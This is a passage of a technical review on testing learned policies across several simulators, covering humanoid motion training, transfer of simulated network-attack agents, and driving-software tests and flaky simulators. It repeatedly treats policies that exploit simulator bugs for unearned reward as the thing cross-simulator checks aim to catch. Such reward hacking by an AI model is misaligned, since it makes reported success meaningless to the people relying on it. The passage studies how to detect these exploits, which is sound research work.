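The paper's abstract reports a 52.8% improvement in MuJoCo. This is the percentage-point difference between training in all three simulators (56.4%) and training in IsaacSim alone (3.6%), the worst of the three on its own. The gain over IsaacGym alone is 6.4 points. All the published rates are consistent with 140 runs, ten for each motion. If the test worked that way, 6.4 points is nine runs, fewer than the ten for a single motion. Someone who had picked IsaacGym at the start would have gained little from adding the other two simulators, but nobody could have known beforehand that it was the best choice.

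Training in more simulators did not always help. A policy trained in both IsaacSim and Genesis did slightly worse in MuJoCo than one trained in Genesis alone. In IsaacGym, however, the policy trained in both reached 40%, compared with 14.3% and 4.3% for policies trained in each separately, so it had learned something from the combination that it could not learn from either simulator alone.

Policies transferred poorly between IsaacGym and IsaacSim, although both use the PhysX engine. Even when two simulators share an engine, differences in version and settings may be enough to break a policy.

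Three simulators are also a very small sample of all possible simulators, so simulation optimization bias should be large. The policies trained in all three succeeded in at least 92.9% of runs in IsaacGym and IsaacSim, and would have looked almost finished if they had been tested only there. In MuJoCo, which was held out of training, they succeeded in little more than half of runs.

Most of these comparisons leave out domain randomization, an alternative that takes less work. Lei and colleagues include it for one motion, called Kobe. Policies trained with randomization in IsaacGym or IsaacSim succeeded in 10% of MuJoCo runs, while the policy trained in all three simulators succeeded in every run. Training in IsaacGym and IsaacSim together also reached only 10%. Results from a single motion can't show that training in several simulators generally beats randomization.

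Policies trained in the simulators one after another tended to forget what they had learned earlier, and on average they did worse in MuJoCo than policies trained in a single simulator. Training in all three simulators in parallel avoided this and took 5.0 seconds per step, compared with 4.7 for Genesis alone, the slowest of the three, and 2.1 for IsaacGym alone.

Finally, they deployed policies on a real Unitree G1 humanoid, and all the deployments succeeded. These policies had been trained in several simulators with parameter randomization. The paper reports no robot trial of a policy trained in only one simulator, so the result shows that the combination works on a robot but not that the additional simulators were necessary.

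### When a mixture is closer to reality

Lei and colleagues also offer a theorem, according to which a mixture of simulators has a reality gap no larger than that of its best member. Let $T_0(\cdot \mid s,a)$ be the distribution of the real robot's next state after action $a$ in state $s$, and $T_i$ the same for simulator $i$. The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ between two distributions is the average distance one has to move probability to turn one into the other. The worst error of simulator $i$ is

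$$\Delta_i = \sup_{s,a} W_1\big(T_0(\cdot \mid s,a),\, T_i(\cdot \mid s,a)\big).$$

Simulator $i$'s estimate of any policy's return is off by at most $C\Delta_i$, where $C$ depends on the discount factor and on how sharply returns change from one state to the next. The same bound applies to a mixture of the simulators, which has the transition function $T_Q = \sum_i w_i T_i$ with weights that add up to 1.

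The proof then assumes that some mixture has a smaller worst-case error than any individual simulator. This assumption is most of what the theorem is supposed to establish. Lei and colleagues defend it by picturing the simulators as points scattered around reality, so that a point between them can lie closer to reality.

The picture is misleading for physics. Over one short time step, a real robot is close to deterministic. If the next state is certain to be $x$, written as the distribution $\delta_x$, then

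$$W_1\Big(\delta_x, \sum_i w_i T_i\Big) = \sum_i w_i\, W_1(\delta_x, T_i).$$

The mixture's error is the weighted average of the individual errors, so in any one situation it can't be lower than the best simulator's error. Suppose a foot really slides 10 mm, and two simulators make it slide 8 mm and 12 mm. An equal mixture is right on average, but it is wrong by 2 mm on each occasion, so the opposite errors don't cancel.

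A mixture can still reduce the worst error over all situations. Suppose one simulator is wrong by 1 mm when the robot stands and 4 mm when it lands from a jump, and the other is wrong by 4 mm when it stands and 1 mm when it lands. The mixture is wrong by 2.5 mm in both situations, so the worst error falls from 4 mm to 2.5 mm. But if both simulators are wrong by 4 mm on landing, so is every mixture of them. The assumption holds, at least for near-deterministic physics, only when the simulators make their worst errors in different situations. Littlewood and Miller's model of coincident failures has a similar condition.

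There are other gaps between the theorem and the system:

- The proof picks the best possible weights, and nobody can work these out without already knowing the real dynamics.
- It compares upper bounds. A lower bound on the mixture's error would settle nothing, and neither does a lower ceiling, unless the single simulators actually reach theirs. The paper asserts that they do and doesn't prove it.
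- In the theorem, the simulator changes at random at every time step. PolySim runs each simulated robot in one engine, so training maximises the average of the returns in the three engines.

As with domain randomization, averaging returns can still favour an exploit that yields high returns in only one engine. The theorem concerns how accurately a mixture predicts returns and doesn't address such exploits. The success rates in MuJoCo are better evidence for the method than the proof is.

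### Attack agents in network simulators

Similar transfer problems arise in simulators that don't model physics. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) trained agents to attack simulated computer networks in the CyberWheel simulator, then moved them, without retraining, to two simulators from other teams, NetSecGame and CyberBattleSim. The simulators describe hosts and attacks quite differently, so the agents needed a translator.

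The translator is based on the usual stages of an attack, such as finding machines, breaking into one and taking data. It converts each simulator's observations into a list of how far the attack on each host has progressed, and converts the agent's choice of host into an action that the simulator accepts. In some experiments, a neural network called an encoder then adjusted the observations so that those from the two simulators were statistically similar. The encoder was trained only on random behaviour in both simulators, without using rewards from the target simulator.

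In CyberBattleSim, the agent had to take over eight machines. With the translator alone, it won none of 20 episodes and took over no machines. With the encoder added, it won all 20 on the same task. Without the encoder, the same position in the observation list meant different things in the two programs, and the agent responded by doing nothing. Someone who saw only the 0% win rate might have suspected an exploit in CyberWheel, but the interface caused the failure.

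The 100% result probably overstates the agent's skill. In the early stages of an attack, the translator issues the same command whichever host the agent selects, and in a later stage it tries all the known vulnerabilities in turn. An agent might therefore complete much of the attack just by continuing to act. The test was also small, with twenty episodes on one chain of machines.

Saika and colleagues also compared agents with one native to an emulator, which runs attacks on real software in virtual machines. They measured how much the agents' mix of action types differed from the native agent's, on a scale where 0 means identical. The transferred agents scored 0.087 and 0.085, and the original CyberWheel agent, which had no wins, scored 0.111. Since losing and winning agents scored so similarly, the measure is weak evidence that a policy would work on a real network. Saika and colleagues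 leave full tests on the emulator to future work.

NetSecGame was more similar to CyberWheel, and there the encoder made little difference to the outcome:

| Version of the agent | Wins in CyberWheel | Wins in NetSecGame | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No translator or encoder | 21.7% | 13.5% | 8.2 |
| Translator | 99.1% | 47.4% | 51.7 |
| Translator and encoder | 60.5% | 45.2% | 15.3 |

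The gap between simulators shrank from 51.7 to 15.3 points because the agent became much worse in CyberWheel; it did not improve in NetSecGame. Saika and colleagues present the change as a 70% reduction in the gap and a sign that the encoder learned something more general. A tester who used the size of the gap to look for exploits would most suspect the agent with only the translator, even though it won more often than the others in both simulators.

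## Testing driving software in several simulators

Engineers have compared simulators more systematically for driving software than for any other kind of agent. Road tests are expensive and dangerous, so developers do most of their testing in simulation. *Towards a Review on Simulated ADAS AD Testing* (2023) counts 181 simulators that can run driver-assistance or self-driving software. Tests are also fairly easy to move between simulators, since a road can be stored as a short list of points and the result is often a pass or fail.

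These engineers want to know which failures are real, whereas someone hunting for exploits wants to know which successes are real. The two problems are similar because the programs that generate driving tests are also optimisers. They search for situations in which the car fails, so a simulator bug that makes a well-driven car crash helps them, just as a bug that awards unearned points helps a policy. A failure that occurs in only one simulator may therefore mean that the test generator has exploited a bug in that simulator.

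### One warning system in two simulators

In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues ran the same tests in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They tested PeVi, a system that warns drivers about pedestrians but does not brake. Each test consisted of five numbers: the car's speed, and the pedestrian's speed, direction and two starting coordinates. A genetic algorithm searched for values that brought the car and the pedestrian close together.

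The search ran 40 times in each simulator and produced 400 tests for each. In all 800 tests, the car came within a metre of the pedestrian or within half a second of a collision. Borg and colleagues counted a safety violation if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian. They then ran each simulator's tests in the other simulator.

| Violations found in | Number | Still a violation in the other simulator | Still close, but PeVi detected the pedestrian | No longer close |
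|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) | 45 | 106 |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) | 0 | 24 |

Of the 171 PreScan tests without a violation, 38 produced one in Pro-SiVIC, so PreScan is not simply the harsher simulator. None of the 164 Pro-SiVIC tests without a violation produced one in PreScan. Overall, the simulators gave the same verdict on 53% of the tests from the PreScan search and 94% of those from the Pro-SiVIC search. The simulators and the software were the same, so the rate of agreement depends heavily on which simulator's search produced the tests. A team that had only rerun Pro-SiVIC tests in PreScan would have thought the two simulators nearly interchangeable.

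In both simulators, PeVi failed to detect the pedestrian in every test where the car drove at 72 km/h or more. No other general conclusion about PeVi held in both.

Some measurements transferred much better than others. The pedestrian's smallest distance from PeVi's warning area differed by less than about a metre in 87% or 88% of tests, depending on the direction of transfer. The shortest time to collision, which relies on each simulator's model of the car's sensors, differed by more than 3.5 seconds in 49% of tests in one direction and 30% in the other. Borg and colleagues recommend test objectives that depend as little as possible on a simulator's internals, which is also good advice for finding exploits.

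The comparison took a lot of work, including a two-month research visit to move the software. The team removed buildings and shadows to make the scenes match, but the pedestrian was still a running man in one simulator and a sprinting woman in the other.

### Digital siblings

Some large companies have a digital twin, a simulator built to copy one particular vehicle. Building one can take years, so Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, asked whether two general-purpose simulators, which they call digital siblings, could together predict a twin's results. They used BeamNG, which models a car as a flexible structure of masses and springs, and Udacity, which uses the PhysX engine and treats the car as rigid.

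The software under test was a neural network that steers a car to keep it in its lane. The method has four steps:

1. In each simulator, a search program generates roads and favours those on which the car comes closest to leaving its lane or does leave it. It sorts the roads into cells by number of turns and sharpness of the sharpest bend.
2. Each simulator runs the roads that the search found in the other.
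3. For each simulator, the method calculates the share of roads in each cell on which the car failed.
4. It multiplies the two shares, so a cell gets a high value only if the car often failed in both simulators.

For example, roads with three turns and a particular sharpness caused failures in Udacity but none in BeamNG, so the product of the two results was zero. The car did not fail on those roads in the twin either.

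Multiplying the two failure rates is a crude way to measure agreement, though. If the car fails on half the roads in a cell in each simulator, the product is 0.25 whether it fails on the same half or on opposite halves. Biagiola and colleagues ran every road in both simulators, so they could have counted the joint failures directly.

The study's digital twin simulates the Donkey Car, a 1:16-scale electric car. In earlier work, three driving networks steered the simulated and real cars in statistically indistinguishable ways. This is some evidence that the twin is faithful, but the study did not check the predicted failures on the real car.

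The next table shows how well the failure rates in each cell correlated with those in the twin, where 1 is a perfect linear match. Some networks drove using the simulators' own images, and others used images that another neural network had made to look like photographs.

| Driving network | Images | BeamNG alone | Udacity alone | Siblings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave-2 | Simulated | 0.650 | 0.583 | 0.710 |
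| Chauffeur | Simulated | 0.733 | 0.588 | 0.700 |
| Epoch | Simulated | 0.561 | 0.428 | 0.571 |
| Dave-2 | Made realistic | 0.391 | 0.377 | 0.457 |
| Chauffeur | Made realistic | 0.417 | 0.337 | 0.422 |
| Epoch | Made realistic | 0.469 | 0.521 | 0.450 |

The siblings had the highest correlation with the twin in four of the six cases, but the gain was small: they averaged 0.55, against 0.54 for BeamNG alone and 0.47 for Udacity alone. When Biagiola and colleagues measured how far the car strayed from the lane centre instead of how often it failed, BeamNG alone correlated better with the twin than the siblings. The main benefit of using both is that a team doesn't need to know in advance which simulator is better, much as with PolySim's three simulators. Even the siblings' average correlation leaves about 70% of the variation in the twin's failures unexplained.

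### Rewarding agreement during the search

In the digital siblings method, each search sees only one simulator, so it can spend hours refining roads that cause failures only there. Sorokin and colleagues designed MultiSim to avoid this by running every road in two simulators during the search:

1. Generate 20 random roads, each described by five angles and five lengths.
2. Run the driving software on every road in both simulators, and record how far the car strays from the centre of its lane.
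3. Score each road on four objectives: a large deviation in the first simulator, a large deviation in the second, a small difference between the two, and little resemblance to earlier roads.
4. Keep the roads with the best combinations of scores, and replace some of the weaker ones with new random roads.
5. Create further roads by swapping the ends of two existing ones or changing an angle or a length, then return to step 2.
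6. When the time runs out, list the roads on which the car strayed more than 2.2 m in both simulators.

The third objective rewards agreement between the simulators. Without it, the search could favour a road on which the car swerves wildly in one simulator and barely leaves its lane in the other.

Sorokin and colleagues tested three lane-keeping networks (DAVE-2, ViT and TCP) using pairs of simulators drawn from BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey Car. To check the failures, they took a sample of the roads where the searches reported them and ran each road five times in the simulator left out of the search. They counted a failure as valid only if the car failed all five times. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for searches in a single simulator. The study included no trials on a real road, so the valid failures were confirmed only in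 simulation.

The comparison with single simulators is less impressive than it looks. A failure found in simulator A alone had to recur in both B and C. A failure that MultiSim found in A and B had already passed half of that test, and only had to recur in C. For any given set of failures in A,

$$P(B \text{ and } C \mid A) = P(B \mid A)\,P(C \mid A \text{ and } B),$$

so the rate on the left can't exceed the last factor on the right. MultiSim would probably have had a higher rate even if its search had done nothing except discard failures that didn't recur in B. The comparison with digital siblings is fairer because both methods used two simulators and left one out, but there the difference is only five points.

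Comparing the number of valid failures found in the same time avoids this problem, and the results are mixed. For DAVE-2, no MultiSim pairing found significantly more than the single-simulator searches, and the pairing of BeamNG and Udacity found fewer than either of them alone. For TCP, the same pairing found significantly more than Udacity or Donkey alone.

Individual results also varied widely around the averages. With BeamNG and Donkey in the search and Udacity as the check, 99% of failures were valid for DAVE-2 and 98% for ViT, but only about 26% for TCP. Sorokin and colleagues noticed that the car steers less sharply in Udacity than in the other two simulators. They suggest that this may explain why Udacity caused many failures when used in a search but seemed reliable as a check. A simulator in which the car fails easily will confirm almost any failure. Likewise, a second simulator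 in which a task is too easy, as the pendulum task in Bullet seems to have been, will confirm almost any success, including some from exploits.

Digital siblings were more efficient than MultiSim in one simulator pairing, BeamNG with Udacity. For DAVE-2, they found their first valid failure after 34% of the available time on average, compared with 56% for MultiSim. They were also faster for ViT but slower for TCP. With BeamNG and Donkey, MultiSim was significantly faster for DAVE-2, taking 40% of the available time compared with 57% for digital siblings.

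### Predicting disagreement

Running every road in both simulators takes a lot of computing time, so Sorokin and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a road's shape whether BeamNG and Donkey would give different verdicts. For DAVE-2, they trained on 580 roads where the simulators agreed and 572 where they disagreed. The best classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its F1 score was between 0.74 and 0.83, depending on the driving network. MultiSim then skipped any road whose predicted probability of disagreement was above 0.7.

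The paper reports that this increased the number of valid failures by about 38% on average, but nearly all of that came from TCP, where the mean rose from 4.1 to 8.3 per run. It rose from 23.0 to 25.3 for DAVE-2 and from 15.5 to 15.8 for ViT.

In the paper's example, the predicted disagreements lay between the easy roads and the ones that made the car fail. This is to be expected, because a small difference in physics or rendering can change the test result only if the car is already close to the line between passing and failing. Some of the disagreements seem to come from rendering. In BeamNG, but not in the other two simulators, the car often moved into the wrong lane shortly before the road ended.

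Someone looking for exploits would instead run the cases in which such a classifier predicts disagreement. Sorokin and colleagues took a similar approach when collecting their training data, changing MultiSim to reward large differences between the simulators.

A high overall rate of agreement can also hide disagreement about the cases that matter. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared fast, simplified simulators with slow, detailed ones on two driving systems. The simulators' verdicts matched in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX. In most of these matching scenarios, the car passed in both simulators, and only 1.7% of all scenarios were failures in both. Of the scenarios that failed in at least one simulator, only about 7% failed in both for Autoware Mini and 4% for FrenetiX. Simplified simulators can be expected to miss some failures, but the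 overall agreement rates give little idea of how many.

SimFusion uses a classifier to predict whether a fast simulator and a detailed one will agree on a scenario. It runs the scenario in the fast simulator if it predicts agreement, and in the detailed one otherwise. This found about twice as many confirmed failures as testing in the detailed simulator alone. But when the team took a sample of scenarios that the car had passed in the fast simulator and reran them in the detailed one, the car failed 20% of them in an emergency-braking task and 16% for FrenetiX.

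### Simulators that disagree with themselves

A test is flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails without any change to it. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how common flaky tests are in five set-ups. They generated 1,000 random tests for each (100 for Transfuser, which is slow) and ran every test ten times. Most tests checked four requirements, such as staying in lane and keeping a safe distance from other cars. The table shows the share of tests with mixed verdicts on whichever requirement had the most.

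| Simulator | Driving system | Tests with mixed verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA | CARLA's built-in driver | 16% |
| CARLA | Pylot | 6% |
| CARLA | Transfuser | 40% |
| BeamNG | BeamNG's built-in driver | 74% |
| BeamNG | The same driver on an empty single-lane road | 1% |

Amini and colleagues call this hard flakiness. They also measured soft flakiness, where a quantity such as the distance to the nearest car varies between runs even if the verdict stays the same. Between 4% and 98% of tests varied noticeably in this way, depending on the set-up and the requirement. An earlier study, *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), found that 1% to 5% of its tests were flaky and discarded them.

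Amini and colleagues watched recordings of 40 flaky tests and found something physically impossible in only one, where the streets disappeared. In the others, the car behaved erratically or small timing differences led to different outcomes. In one test, for example, the car hit a bicycle on one run and avoided it on another.

Such noise can look exactly like a difference between simulators. Suppose a test fails with probability $p_A$ in simulator A and $p_B$ in simulator B. If someone runs it once in each, the verdicts differ with probability

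$$p_A(1-p_B) + p_B(1-p_A).$$

If the two simulators are identical and a test fails in each with probability $p$, the verdicts still differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 50% for a test that fails half the time.

The BeamNG results show how large this effect can be. Running each test once found 240 failures to stay in lane. Running each test ten times and keeping the worst result found 669. The number of tests with mixed verdicts on this requirement was also 669, so apparently no test failed all ten times. If all 669 were equally likely to fail, $p$ was about 0.36, and two single runs in the same simulator would disagree on 46% of them, or about 31% of all the tests. (Not all of the paper's counts fit together so well. For CARLA's built-in driver and the distance from other cars, single runs found no failures and repeated runs found 645, although only 66 tests had mixed verdicts.)

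Noise probably explains little of the disagreement in the other studies. Digital siblings and MultiSim both used empty roads, like the set-up in which only 1% of tests were flaky. Borg and colleagues ran every Pro-SiVIC test 20 times and used the most common result, because about a fifth of the messages from the simulator never reached PeVi. Their results are also too one-sided for random noise, which would have produced violations in PreScan for at least a few of the 164 tests that had none in Pro-SiVIC.

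Rates of flakiness differ greatly between simulators. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025) ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each. The number of traffic violations varied between runs in 40 of them (31.3%). In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, none of 200 scenarios varied. The driving systems were different, but the researchers had fixed the sources of randomness in the one they used with CARLA, so the variation very probably came from the simulator. They suggest possible causes including parallel tasks finishing in a different order, rounding errors, and code that relies on the computer's real clock.

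The software under test can also cause results to vary between runs. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes a lift-dispatching program that uses a randomised search, so it makes different decisions on repeated runs even though its simulator is deterministic. Many trained policies also choose their actions partly at random.

Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 scenarios ten times each to check a simulator before the main experiment. Repeated runs are just as necessary when looking for exploits, because an unreliable strategy, like the one in Q\*bert, can fail in a second simulator by chance.

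Noise can also hide a bug that is present in every run. In the CARLA scenario with the most varied results, the car drove straight through a street barrier in all ten runs. CARLA recorded from zero to five collisions per run, so in some runs the collision count showed no problem.
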